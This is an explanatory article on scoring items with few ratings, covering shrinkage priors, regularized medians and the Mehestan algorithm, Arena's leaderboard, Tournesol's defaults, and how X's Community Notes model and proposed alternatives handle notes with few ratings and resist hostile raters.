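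TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match Xbox players, stores an estimate of each player's skill and a standard deviation for it. By default a newcomer starts at 25 with a standard deviation of 25/3. A newcomer who beats another newcomer rises to about 29.2, and the standard deviation falls to about 7.2. Later games move the estimate less, because the standard deviation keeps shrinking.

Leaderboards based on TrueSkill often rank players by the estimate minus three standard deviations, which is pessimistic like the lower bound in the last section. This score is 0 for a newcomer and about 7.6 after the win.

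### How Arena adds a new model

Arena, formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, is a public leaderboard of AI models. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Under its leaderboard policy, Arena (2026) does not list an AI model until it has at least 1,000 votes, and typically more. A prior with a = 1 counts as about four comparisons, so it would hardly affect a score based on 1,000 votes.

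Arena may show new models to visitors more often, which helps them reach the threshold sooner. Since July 2025, it has also given less weight to votes on models that appear more often, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This gives new models a fairer share of influence on the fit but widens the margins of error. Arena shows that uncertainty as a range of possible ranks beside each model's position, but still sorts the list by estimated score.

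Luck still affects scores that pass a threshold. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 11 Elo points. Arena lets companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized because a company can then publish only its best result. If ten equally good versions each received 1,000 votes, the highest score would be about 17 points too high on average. Shrinkage would correct for this in advance. Arena instead marks such a score as preliminary until the released model has enough fresh votes. In its reply to the criticism, Arena argued that the bias disappears quickly.

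Arena's *Product Changelog* records a bigger change on 30 July 2026, the launch of AutoEval, which can score a model before people have voted on it. Arena trained a reward model on millions of past votes to predict human preferences. AutoEval takes real prompts and other models' answers from the site, has the new model answer the same prompts, and uses the reward model to pick the preferred answers. Arena combines these results with human votes on the other models, labels the resulting score "AutoEval", and updates it once enough people have voted.

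To test this, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and scored models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time. That is good accuracy for a score available within an hour, and probably far better than starting every model at the average. But even with a high correlation across more than 40 models, the score for one of them can be far off, most likely the one whose answers differ most from those in the training votes.

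## Does a median protect an item that has only a few raters?

People can gain influence under the limits in the last section by submitting more comparisons, and under an average of scores by submitting more extreme scores. Suppose five honest raters give an item scores between 1.8 and 2.2, averaging 2, and two hostile raters each give it −10. The average falls to −1.43. The median, the middle score when all the scores are sorted, falls only from 2.0 to 1.9.

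A median depends on how many scores fall on each side of it, not on how far away they are. If more than half of an item's raters are honest, its median stays within the range of the honest scores, whatever scores the others give.

An item with few ratings may not have an honest majority. If its only rater is hostile and rates it −10, its median is −10. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) argue that large services must expect this because honest people can't rate everything, so some items will have no honest raters. A scale with fixed ends, such as one to five stars, limits the damage, but a sole rater can still set the median to either end.

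The median can also be unstable when an item has many raters. If 500 people say 0 and 500 say 5, every number from 0 to 5 is a median, and Allouah and colleagues take the one closest to zero. If one more person says 5, the median moves from 0 to 5.

### Adding a default to the median

Allouah and colleagues combine the median with the squared penalty from the first section. Their quadratically regularized median is the number z that minimizes

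z²/(2L) + Σ|z − score|

The sum runs over the item's raters, and on its own it would give the ordinary median. The first term penalizes moving away from zero, the default. The designer chooses L, a positive number. A small L makes the penalty strong, and as L grows without limit the result becomes the ordinary median.

Suppose n raters agree on a positive score s. For z between 0 and s, the slope of the whole expression is z/L − n, which is zero at z = nL. If nL is less than s, the minimum is there. If nL is larger, the expression keeps falling until z reaches s and rises after that, so the minimum is at s. The item's score is therefore

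min(s, nL)

With L = 0.1, three raters who all say 2 produce a score of 0.3. If the only rater is hostile and says −10, the score is −0.1, and it would still be −0.1 if that rater said −1,000.

When raters disagree, each score above z pulls z up with a strength of 1, each score below pulls it down with a strength of 1, and the penalty pulls it towards zero with a strength of z/L. If no rater's score lies between zero and the result, the item's score is L × (number of raters above it − number below it). The table compares this rule, at L = 0.1, with the ordinary average, the ordinary median and the shrunken average from the first section (prior mean 0, k = 10).

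| Ratings | Average | Median | Shrunken average | Regularized median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | undefined | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| One hostile rater at −10 | −10 | −10 | −0.91 | −0.10 |
| Three honest raters at 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Three honest at 2, one hostile at −10 | −1 | 2 | −0.29 | 0.20 |
| Forty honest at 2, ten hostile at −10 | −0.40 | 2 | −0.33 | 2 |

The regularized median stays near a cautious default when an item has few ratings and behaves like an ordinary median when it has many. A shrunken average also protects new items if the scale has fixed ends. On a scale of one to five stars with a prior mean of three and k = 10, a single rater can move an unrated item by at most 0.18 stars. But a large hostile minority can still lower the shrunken average substantially. If 70 people give an item 4.5 stars and 30 hostile raters give it one star, the shrunken average is 3.41,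 while a regularized median with its default at three stars and L = 0.1 is 4.5.

### What the protection costs

A median gives no extra weight to strong opinions, and with few raters the regularized version gives almost none to moderate ones either. Under L = 0.1, an item that two people score at 5 gets 0.2, while an item that three people score at 0.5 gets 0.3 and ranks higher. Among new items, the score is roughly proportional to the number of supporters minus the number of critics, so an item can rise simply because more people saw it. The shrunken average with k = 10 would put the first item well ahead, with a score of 0.83 against 0.12 for the second.

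Under a regularized median, exceptional items need the most raters to move away from the default. With k = 10, a shrunken average is always halfway from the default to the raters' average after ten ratings. With L = 0.1, the regularized median takes ten raters to move halfway if they all say 2, and 50 if they all say 10. This is a harsher version of the Clemente problem. The regularized median has one advantage, which is that the default stops affecting the score once enough raters agree. Twenty raters who all say 2 produce a score of exactly 2, whereas a shrunken average never quite reaches it.

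The penalty is equivalent to a prior, and L = 0.1 makes that prior a strong assumption. The regularized median is the most probable true quality if true qualities follow a Gaussian distribution with variance L and each rating differs from the true quality by Laplace noise, which has thicker tails than Gaussian noise. At L = 0.1, true qualities have a standard deviation of 0.32, so an item whose true quality is 2 would be more than six standard deviations from the mean. This is why three raters can't establish that quality.

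The choice of L can also determine which item ranks higher. If three people score a new item at 2 and 100 people score an established one at 0.25, the new item leads 0.30 to 0.25 at L = 0.1 but trails 0.15 to 0.25 at L = 0.05. If both values of L are defensible, the prior determines the order.

### Why no rater can move a score by more than L

Let F(z) be the expression we minimize before a new rater arrives, and let q be the value of z that minimizes it. As z grows, the slope of the penalty rises by 1/L per unit, and the slope of the sum of distances never falls. So at a distance d from q, the slope of F is at least d/L in absolute value.

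The new rater adds a term |z − score|, whose slope is always between −1 and 1. At the new lowest point this slope has to cancel the slope of F, so the slope of F there can be at most 1 in size. Therefore d/L ≤ 1, and the score has moved by at most L. (At a rater's own score the slope jumps, but the same argument works with the range of slopes on either side of the jump.)

Allouah and colleagues call an aggregator L-Lipschitz resilient if discarding everything that any one person submitted changes each item's score by at most L. They prove that neither the average nor the ordinary median is resilient for any value of L. With a resilient aggregator, ten hostile raters can move a score by at most 10L, and someone who has already voted can move it by at most 2L by switching from one extreme to the other. If some people's votes count for less, the limit shrinks in proportion.

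The property also helps protect privacy. Adding random noise proportional to L to the published scores makes it hard to tell whether a particular person voted. However, the noise would be about as large as one rater's effect, so it would blur the scores of items with few raters the most.

The limit restricts how far one rater can move a score, but a small move can still change whether an item is hidden or where it ranks. If L = 0.1 and a site hides everything that scores below −0.05, one hostile rater can hide an unrated item. If thousands of unrated items share a score of zero, one critic can push any of them below all the others. A smaller L shrinks the drop, but the item still ranks last among them because the others remain at exactly zero.

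### Putting raters on a common scale

Real raters differ in how harshly they score, but so far we have treated a score of 2 as meaning the same thing whoever gave it. When an item has few ratings, its score may depend more on who rated it than on its quality. Allouah and colleagues give the example of a research paper whose reviewers happen to be harsh.

A simple remedy is to rescale each person's scores so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1. This fails when people rate different items. If somebody rates only excellent films, the one they score lowest still gets a 0. Allouah and colleagues prove that reasonable methods that rescale each person's scores independently of everyone else's can't reliably recover people's preferences, even when everybody shares them.

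The paper that introduces Mehestan, a four-step algorithm, illustrates the problem with four items whose true scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half of the raters, group A, score only the first three items, and the other half, group B, score only the last three. All the raters agree about quality, but the two groups use different scales.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
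| Group A's scores | −3 | −2 | 0 | – |
| Group B's scores | – | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Group A after step 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | – |
| Group B after step 1 | – | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Group A after step 3 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | – |
| Group B after step 3 | – | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

1. Mehestan rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1. The groups now disagree about items 2 and 3, although their preferences are identical.
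2. It looks for pairs of items that two people have both scored, with each person giving the two items different scores. The ratio of one person's gap to the other's suggests how far to stretch a scale. Both groups have a gap of 0.67 between items 2 and 3, so neither scale needs stretching.
3. It compares people's scores on the items they share and shifts each person's whole scale towards the others. Group A moves down by 0.17 and group B moves up by 0.17, after which they agree on everything.
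4. It takes the regularized median of each item's adjusted scores.

With enough raters, the final scores are −0.17, 0.17, 0.83 and 1.17, and the gaps between them are proportional to the gaps between the true scores.

For the stretching and shifting, Mehestan needs an average that a few hostile people can't distort. It starts from a regularized median and cuts off any value more than nL/4 away from it, where n is the number of people who supply a value. It then averages the results. The permitted range is narrow when n is small. Once n reaches 8Δ/L, where Δ is the size of the largest value, nothing is cut off and the result is the exact average.

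A hostile rater can affect an item's score both by rating it and by distorting other people's scales. To keep the total effect within L, Mehestan runs each step with a limit of L/7. If L is 0.1, one person's rating can directly move an item by at most 0.014, and item 4 needs 82 raters to reach its proper score of 1.17.

The default score of 0 is also less neutral than it looks, because the first step sets everyone's least-liked item to 0, so the default tends to lie near the bottom of the scale. In the example, an unrated item falls between items 1 and 2. A person who has rated only one item reveals nothing about their scale, and Mehestan sets that item's rescaled score to 0. If nobody else has rated the item, it stays at its default, whether the person loved it or hated it.

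### How many ratings the guarantee needs

Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan is L-Lipschitz resilient and that it can recover preferences that everybody shares, apart from the choice of zero and unit. For the second guarantee, every two raters must have at least one pair of items in common to which each gave different scores. Every item must also have more than N₀ raters, where

N₀ = (8/L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest nonzero gap)²

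In the four-item example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so N₀ is 1,280 at L = 0.1. The number of raters required rises in proportion to the protection against each rater, so halving L doubles N₀ to 2,560.

Part of this drawback is unavoidable. If one person can move a score by at most L, then n people can move it by at most nL. With L = 0.1, no rule could raise an item from 0 to 2 with fewer than 20 voters. Allouah and colleagues leave open how much of the rest is due to their particular algorithm. They also conjecture that no rule with such a limit is guaranteed to recover preferences that only a majority shares.

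The guarantee does little directly to help an item with three raters, and its conditions are hard to meet even for popular items, because most pairs of users on a large site have rated nothing in common. The formula is also very cautious. With 300 items of random quality, two will usually be almost tied, which raises N₀ to something like a trillion raters per item. In simulations, Mehestan can do well with far fewer.

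### The simulations

Allouah and colleagues simulated 150 voters and 300 items. They drew the items' true scores from a Gaussian distribution, gave each honest voter a random scale and shift, and gave every voter the same chance of scoring any given item. They then made the missing scores uneven by removing the ratings that half the voters gave the best fifth of the items and those that the other half gave the worst fifth. They measured how well each method's scores correlated with the true ones, averaged over 20 runs.

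The ordinary median failed to recover the true scores because it doesn't correct for voters' different scales. Mehestan recovered them when voters had scored enough of the items. A simpler method, which rescales each voter's scores from 0 to 1 and then takes the median, didn't recover them even with more data.

When ratings were scarcest, however, the simpler method did better than Mehestan. Allouah and colleagues suggest that too few voters had items in common for Mehestan to compare their scales. The same may well be true of a service where most items have few raters. Mehestan can still work if the same people also rate some popular items, because it can learn their scales from those and apply them to the obscure ones. The simulation didn't include such popular items.

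They then added malicious voters, who all gave the same random scores and rated every item, while honest voters rated about 8% of the items. Without a limit on each voter's influence, Mehestan did poorly, because the malicious voters could distort everyone's scale. With L = 0.1 it did better, and without malicious voters this setting reduced accuracy only slightly.

That is useful evidence for the limit, but it comes from an easy case. The honest voters all had the same preferences and made no errors. The attackers chose random scores and didn't seek out items that no honest person had rated, though that threat motivated the method. And a correlation across 300 items can be high even if the least-rated items have inaccurate scores.

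### What Tournesol assumes about a new video

Tournesol, the video-rating platform from the last section, applies a version of this method to real people's judgments. Its volunteers compare YouTube videos and judge which ones deserve to be recommended more widely. Its open-source software, Solidago, turns each person's comparisons into scores with a generalized Bradley–Terry model, puts them on a common scale with Mehestan, and combines the scores for each video. The default settings come from Tournesol's *Pipeline*, a page in Solidago's documentation.

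A video that nobody has rated scores zero. Tournesol sets zero so that 15% of raters' scores fall below it, which amounts to assuming that 15% of rated videos are worse than a random one. People presumably choose to compare videos they think are worth watching, so a random YouTube video should be worse than most of them.

This default seems reasonable for a video drawn at random from YouTube. It may be too low for a video just added to Tournesol, since whoever added it probably thought it was better than a random one. The 15% figure also has a large effect compared with that of a few ratings. Tournesol sets the unit of its scale so that roughly 90% of scores lie within one unit of the median. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, zero is about 0.63 units below the median. Placing zero at the median instead would raise an unrated video by about 0.63 units relative to the others.

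Tournesol uses L = 0.1, so the same lift would take more than six new raters, even if each had the largest effect the limit allows. In the final step, which combines people's scores for a video, one vote can't move the result by much more than 0.1 units. But Tournesol also sets L to 0.1 in each of the steps that put raters on a common scale. Mehestan's proof needed L/7 in each step to keep the total within L, so the limit on one person's total effect in Tournesol is looser than 0.1.

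### Votes from untrusted users

Limiting each person's influence does little if one person can open a thousand accounts, so Tournesol gives each user a trust score. People with an email address from a trusted domain start at 0.8, and users can raise each other's scores by vouching for one another. An account with no trusted address and no vouches has a score of zero.

Tournesol gives each video an allowance of extra voting rights, which it uses to raise the votes of the video's least trusted raters. If voting rights equalled trust, a video rated only by untrusted users would stay at its default. The allowance is 2 plus 10% of the total trust of the video's raters, and it can't raise anyone above one full vote.

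If 20 untrusted accounts are the only raters of a video, they share an allowance of two votes, so each gets a tenth of a vote. A thousand such accounts would still share two votes. Under the regularized median with L = 0.1, they could push the video's score no lower than −0.2. If ten raters with a trust score of 0.8 join the 20 accounts, the allowance rises to 2.8 votes and each untrusted account gets 0.14 of a vote. The trusted raters then have eight votes against the untrusted accounts' 2.8.

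The protection is weakest when a video is new. The basic allowance lets new videos get a score before any trusted user has seen them. If nobody else has rated a video, one or two untrusted accounts can each cast a full vote, so an attacker needs only two fake accounts to use up the allowance. Two untrusted critics can also outvote one trusted supporter.

Tournesol lets people keep their ratings private, and a private rating carries half the weight of a public one. A new video whose only rater keeps their rating private therefore moves about half as far from its default.

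### Does praise or criticism count for more?

Tournesol replaces the median in the final step with the 0.2 quantile, the level with a fifth of the scores below it and four fifths above. This makes individual scores pull unequally on a new video's result. Without the penalty, the result settles where the total upward pull from the scores above it equals the total downward pull from those below. Four times as many scores lie above the 0.2 quantile as below it, so each score below must pull four times as hard.

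On this reading, one critic moves a new video's score four times as far as one supporter does. The score is positive only if people who scored the video above zero hold more than 80% of the voting rights behind it. This holds whether a video has five raters or a thousand.

The software may not work this way round. The documentation lists the value 0.2 without giving the formula. The equation in the paper that describes Solidago seems to put more weight on scores above the result, which would give the 0.8 quantile. One supporter would then count as much as four critics. According to a code history from Tournesol (2025), a developer changed the function in May 2024 to use an asymmetric Huber loss, which is curved near each rater's score and close to a straight line further away, with a different slope on each side. It is unclear from the description which side is steeper.

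The table shows both readings for a new video when each rater has a full vote, L is 0.1, the stronger pull is 1, and everyone's score is well away from zero.

| Raters of the new video | 0.2 quantile | 0.8 quantile |
|---|---|---|
| One supporter | 0.025 | 0.100 |
| One critic | −0.100 | −0.025 |
| Three supporters, one critic | −0.025 | 0.275 |
| Five supporters, one critic | 0.025 | 0.475 |

The exact sizes depend on how the code scales the two pulls, but the four-to-one ratio does not. With three supporters and one critic, the video falls below an unrated video on the first reading and rises well above it on the second.

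The 0.2 quantile seems the more likely reading, because a function with its quantile set to 0.2 would normally return that quantile, and it is easy to reverse a sign by mistake in a printed equation. Anyone with the software could check by running the final step on a single positive score and then on a single negative one.

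## How does Community Notes treat a note with few ratings?

Tournesol's default affects where a new video ranks, while X's Community Notes determines whether everyone who sees a post also sees a note below it. A note with no ratings stays hidden from ordinary readers, and the scoring model makes that default hard to overcome.

### From draft to publication

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems run by outside developers have also written notes, but people still do all the rating. X publishes the scoring code and the ratings, so outsiders can study the system in unusual detail.

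*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written from inside X's own team, describes the three statuses an algorithm can give a note: Helpful, Not Helpful and Needs More Ratings. A note becomes Helpful, and visible to everyone, when people who usually disagree find it helpful. Every note starts as Needs More Ratings, which is also its status when the ratings don't establish either of the other two. Ordinary readers can't distinguish Needs More Ratings from Not Helpful, because the note doesn't appear in either case.

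Under rules that X documented in March 2025, a note that passes still has to wait at least 30 minutes, and up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that it will lose its Helpful status. The model partly uses the ratings of other notes on the same post. This resembles taking a prior from similar items, except that it can only delay a note. A note's status locks two weeks after the note is written.

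Most notes never become Helpful. Laprevotte counted 857,256 notes written between 10 November 2025 and 30 August 2026, of which X published 91,670, or 10.7%. In June 2026, 54% of the notes with the status Needs More Ratings had fewer than ten ratings, according to Miller and colleagues.

### The model, term by term

The main scoring model, called Core, comes from Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*. It counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

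predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the leniency of this rater.
- iₙ is the helpfulness of this note, which is the score that decides its status.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, on a scale that runs from negative to positive.

The model estimates viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, with no information about anyone's politics. The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. The score iₙ therefore measures support that neither lenient raters nor a shared viewpoint can explain.

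The fitting procedure minimizes the squared prediction errors plus two penalties, which are 0.15 times the squares of μ, iᵤ and iₙ, and 0.03 times the squares of fᵤ and fₙ. To become Helpful, a note needs a score of at least 0.40, a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and at least five ratings, and it must pass some further checks. Wojcik and colleagues reported these penalties and the 0.40 threshold in 2022, and Laprevotte reported the same values in late 2026.

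X's software currently scales the 0.15 penalty by the average number of ratings per note, which is now about 60. This produces Laprevotte's figure of 8.97 imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness, mentioned in the first section. The prior therefore gets stronger when notes attract more ratings on average, even if nobody changes a setting. The 2022 data had about 18 ratings per note, so under the same scaling the penalty would have equaled only 2.6 imaginary ratings.

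The penalty on viewpoints is five times weaker, so the model attributes support to a shared viewpoint where possible. Suppose 12 people all rate a note helpful, and the model would expect 0.2 from each of them based on μ and their own leniency. The results below are for fixed rater values, with both penalties scaled in the same way.

| Raters' viewpoints | Note's helpfulness iₙ | Note's viewpoint fₙ | Meets both limits |
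|---|---|---|---|
| Six at −0.5, six at +0.5 | 0.46 | 0 | yes |
| All twelve at +0.5 | 0.27 | 0.67 | no |

The ratings are identical, but in the second case the model attributes much of the support to viewpoint.

### How many ratings a note needs

Call μ + iᵤ + fᵤ × fₙ the starting prediction, since it leaves out the note's own helpfulness. The difference between a rating and its starting prediction is the residual. A note with k ratings then has the score

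iₙ = average residual × k / (k + 8.97)

This is the shrinkage formula from the first section with a prior mean of zero. The score reaches 0.40 only if the average residual is at least 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k).

| Ratings k | Average residual needed | Highest average starting prediction at which unanimous helpful ratings are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.12 | −0.12 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
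| 100 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Because no rating can exceed 1, a note with five ratings can have an average residual of 1.12 only if the average starting prediction is −0.12 or lower. The raters would have to be so harsh, or so opposed to the note's viewpoint, that the average prediction falls below the lowest rating on the form. Five ratings are the official minimum, but five unanimous helpful ratings will almost never be enough.

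If the starting predictions average 0.2, a note needs nine ratings, all of them helpful. With one unhelpful rating, it needs 11 helpful ones. This fits the experience of Miller and colleagues, who put the effective minimum at ten ratings.

This prior treats helpful notes as rarer than they are. As the first section showed, the prior weight equals the noise variance of a single rating divided by the variance in true quality. When Goyal and colleagues fitted a similar model to ratings from 2024, its predictions of unseen ratings had a mean squared error of 0.082. If that is roughly the noise variance, a prior weight of 8.97 implies that notes' true helpfulness has a standard deviation of about 0.10 around zero. A score of 0.40 would then be four standard deviations above the mean, and fewer than one note in 50,000 would be that helpful, but X publishes about one in ten. The penalty makes more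 sense as a safety margin, and Wojcik and colleagues said they cared more about keeping bad notes out than about missing good ones.

### Waiting for ratings that never come

More ratings of the same quality would make only some of the notes marked Needs More Ratings Helpful. Laprevotte rebuilt Core and examined 529,847 notes that passed all its main checks except the 0.40 threshold. About a third of them (178,783) had an average residual of at least 0.40. These notes would become Helpful if they kept getting similar ratings, because the effect of the imaginary ratings would fade.

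Laprevotte examined the 152,749 of these notes that were at least 180 days old. Of those, 44.3% received no further ratings from established raters after their first day, and 68.8% (about 105,000 notes) received none after three days.

The figure of 178,783 includes some notes that the volume requirement was right to hold back. A note with six enthusiastic ratings has often drawn unusually enthusiastic raters by chance, and later ratings would probably have been lower on average. The same effect exaggerated the early batting averages in the second section.

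A low early score can also reduce a note's chance of getting more ratings. X said in 2024 that a note's current score was one of the criteria for including it in the app's lists of notes to rate. Notes that early raters liked and that may be close to the threshold are more likely to appear there.

The volume requirement also affects which posts get notes. X's own AI system, the Community Writer, tries to predict which posts will get a Helpful note. It skips some posts because too few people will see them to provide ten ratings, and it deletes its own notes if their early ratings are poor. In June 2026, the system produced 52% of Helpful notes while using 22% of all ratings, according to Miller and colleagues. That saves volunteers a lot of time, but a misleading post with a small audience is less likely to get a note.

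### When a helpful rating lowers the score

Suppose a note has 11 ratings and a score of 0.402, just enough for publication. A lenient rater who shares the note's viewpoint now rates it helpful. The starting prediction for this rater was 0.8, so the residual is only 0.2. The note's score falls to 0.392, below the threshold.

In general, a rating lowers the score if its residual is smaller than the score, at least when everything else in the model stays fixed. This can happen without shrinkage too, since any average falls when a below-average value is added. The viewpoint term makes it more common by raising the starting prediction for raters on the note's side, so less of their support counts as helpfulness.

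A reasonable argument for this behaviour is that praise from someone who praises almost everything on their own side is weak evidence that a note will help people on the other side. Ideally, though, weak evidence in favour of a note would still raise its score a little.

### The case for the penalty

The best argument for a strong penalty is that a note's first few ratings predict its later score poorly. Goyal and colleagues took notes from October 2024 that eventually received at least 200 ratings, and scored each one from its first ten ratings alone. A standard model's scores correlated at only about 0.49 with its later scores for the same notes, compared with 0.94 at 160 ratings.

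Laprevotte also tested a weaker penalty, cutting it from 0.15 to 0.05 in the rebuilt model, which lowers the prior weight to about three. The model then published 36,671 notes that X had not. X sometimes asks contributors to rate randomly selected notes, and these ratings give a somewhat independent measure of quality because, unlike most raters, the contributors did not find the note through a post in their own feed. Counting only their helpful and unhelpful verdicts, 81.3% were helpful for the additional notes, compared with 90.8% for the notes X had published.

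So the penalty keeps out weaker notes, although most of the sampled raters found the extra notes helpful too. If 0.05 is a defensible penalty, the prior determined many of those 36,671 verdicts. The exact number is uncertain because the rebuilt model reproduces Core only moderately well.

Less direct evidence comes from a survey that Wojcik and colleagues ran in December 2021. People who saw notes chosen by the model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a simple supermajority vote. But the survey compared whole algorithms rather than penalties alone, and the team also used it to choose between those algorithms. In the next survey, which set a lower minimum score for notes than publication required, the model's notes reduced agreement by 26%.

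The other argument for the penalty is that it protects against coordinated support, because a group of allies has to outweigh the imaginary ratings of zero. This stops a handful of friends but not a well-organized group. In Laprevotte's simulations, five established accounts could push 4.0% of pending notes over the threshold, ten could push 18.3%, and 20 could push 66.5%.

A strong penalty also makes published notes easier to remove, because it leaves many of them just above the threshold. The median published note scored 0.416 in the rebuilt model. One hostile account could suppress 24.4% of the notes that Core had published, and five could suppress 66.4%.

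Withholding a good note also has a downside. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts of misleading posts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and most sharing happens early. To show more of the helpful notes, X tested a second model, the Gaussian scorer, and put it into regular use on 10 November 2025. It can publish notes with fewer ratings after Core has first evaluated them. Its threshold is 0.51, on a separate scale from Core's 0.40. X has also experimented with previews of notes that have strong early ratings from people with different perspectives.

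### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes replacing the threshold with a comparison to X's past decisions. Under this rule, X should publish a new note if it once published a note with weaker evidence.

The rule describes the evidence for a note with eight numbers, four for each side of the viewpoint scale. They are the total support from that side, the total opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far out on the scale. Support and opposition measure how far each rating lies above or below that rater's usual level, up to a cap. One note dominates another if it has at least as much support, at least as many ratings of both kinds and no more opposition, on both sides. The rule publishes a note under four conditions:

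1. It dominates at least five notes that X had published, as they stood when X decided to publish them.
2. No note that X had found Not Helpful dominates it.
3. Its total support is at least 3.0, which takes about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still meet the first three conditions after one more opposing rating of the maximum size, on either side.

The rule adds up support instead of averaging it, so another helpful rating can never make a note lose its place if the precedents and the raters' fitted values stay fixed.

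Laprevotte replayed the ratings of the 857,256 notes in the order in which they arrived. The rule published 105,019 notes against X's 91,670.

| Notes published by | Number | Helpful share among randomly sampled raters |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| X only | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| Precedent rule only | 35,945 | 85.8% |

The difference between the last two rows is within the margin of error. When both systems published a note, the rule published it a median of 0.9 hours sooner, after allowing for X's processing time and waiting period. It also outperformed simpler ways to loosen Core. For example, lowering the threshold to 0.31 added a similar number of notes, and their helpful share was 83.8%.

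The evidence behind these totals is limited, because few of the rule's additions had enough ratings from randomly sampled people to be graded. In a comparison with a rebuilt Gaussian scorer, only 635 of the 11,498 notes that the precedent rule alone added had a grade. Among graded notes, the Gaussian scorer's own additions did better by 2.1 percentage points. Of the notes that the rule added before their status locked, 34.1% no longer qualified on the evidence available when it locked. A replay also can't show how publishing a note would have changed the ratings it later received.

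Using the rule alongside Core makes published notes harder to suppress but pending notes easier to promote. One established account could suppress 5.6% of Core's published notes, down from 24.4%, while five established accounts could promote 17.7% of pending notes, up from 4.0%. Laprevotte tested a stricter version that requires a note to still qualify after losing one supporting rating. This lowered the promotion figure to 11.9%, but it also reduced the number of additions to 19,927 and nearly eliminated the gain in speed.

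This system still has a prior, but it now lies in two thresholds instead of a penalty. Whoever applies the rule must choose how many precedents a note has to dominate and how many opposing ratings it has to withstand. With one precedent instead of five, the rule adds 64,296 notes, and with 50 it adds 13,632, while their helpful share hardly changes. Without the test of an extra opposing rating, it adds 139,019 notes with a helpful share of 82.7%.

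The rule also does little for a note with only a few ratings. Such a note has to match the number of ratings its precedents had on each side, and X chose those precedents with a model that required many ratings. The notes that were published only because of the rule ended up with a median of 50 ratings.

### Giving more weight to some raters

Goyal and colleagues keep the penalty but try to get more information from each rating. In the standard model, everybody's residual counts equally towards a note's score. Their quality-sensitive matrix factorization gives each rater a weight ρᵤ, which measures how strongly that person's ratings respond to helpfulness:

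predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + ρᵤ × iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

With the viewpoints held fixed, the note's score becomes

iₙ = Σ(ρᵤ × residual) / (Σρᵤ² + λ)

Here λ is the prior weight. If every ρᵤ equals 1, this is the standard formula.

The model estimates ρᵤ by comparing a person's residuals with the scores of all the notes that person has rated. ρᵤ is high if the residuals rise and fall with the scores, and low if the person rates at random or only by viewpoint. A penalty pulls the estimate towards 1. In ratings from May to October 2024, the median was 1.01, with a tenth of raters below 0.79 and a tenth above 1.21.

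The sum of squared weights takes the place of k, the number of ratings. Ten ratings from people with a weight of 1.21 count as 14.6 ordinary ratings against the prior, while ten from people with a weight of 0.79 count as only 6.2. A note with few ratings can therefore move away from its default sooner if its raters have high weights.

The main test used the high-traffic notes from October 2024. Goyal and colleagues fixed the raters' values from earlier data, scored each note from its first k ratings, and compared the result with the same model's score a few days later. The errors they report correspond to these correlations:

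| First k ratings | Standard model | Quality-sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 80 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 160 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

In a version that used random samples of each note's ratings, the new model matched the standard model's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings. The reduction was about 27% when the standard model had 20 ratings and 40% when it had 160.

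This is promising for notes with few ratings, but every note in the test eventually received at least 200. The test also compared each model's scores with its own later scores, so a model that settled quickly on a wrong answer would have done well. The standard model in the test used a penalty of 0.02 on every term, while X uses 0.15 and 0.03, so the saving might be different in X's system.

Goyal and colleagues created artificial ratings for notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When 30% of raters ignored helpfulness, the new model's squared error was 26% lower than the standard model's. When all raters responded equally to helpfulness, the error was 6% lower. This test is better evidence of accuracy, though the artificial ratings followed the structure that the new model assumes.

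They also simulated groups that gave the lowest rating to good notes from the other side. The targeted notes' scores moved 8–39% less under the new model. The attackers all had at least 50 earlier ratings, so the model already had some evidence about them. An attacker could rate honestly for months to earn a high weight and then use it against a few chosen notes.

The weights are uncertain for less active raters. Goyal and colleagues split each person's ratings in half and estimated sensitivity from each half, without shrinkage. The two estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but at 0.33 for people with 20 to 50.

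### Why the neutral default gives new raters influence

Raters have a default too, because the penalty on viewpoints keeps a new rater at fᵤ = 0, the middle of the scale, until they have enough ratings to move them. Goyal and colleagues call this default both a strength and a vulnerability. Without it, a few ratings could place someone at an extreme by chance. But the product fᵤ × fₙ is zero for a rater at zero, so the model can't attribute any of that person's support for a note to a shared viewpoint and counts all of it as evidence that the note is helpful.

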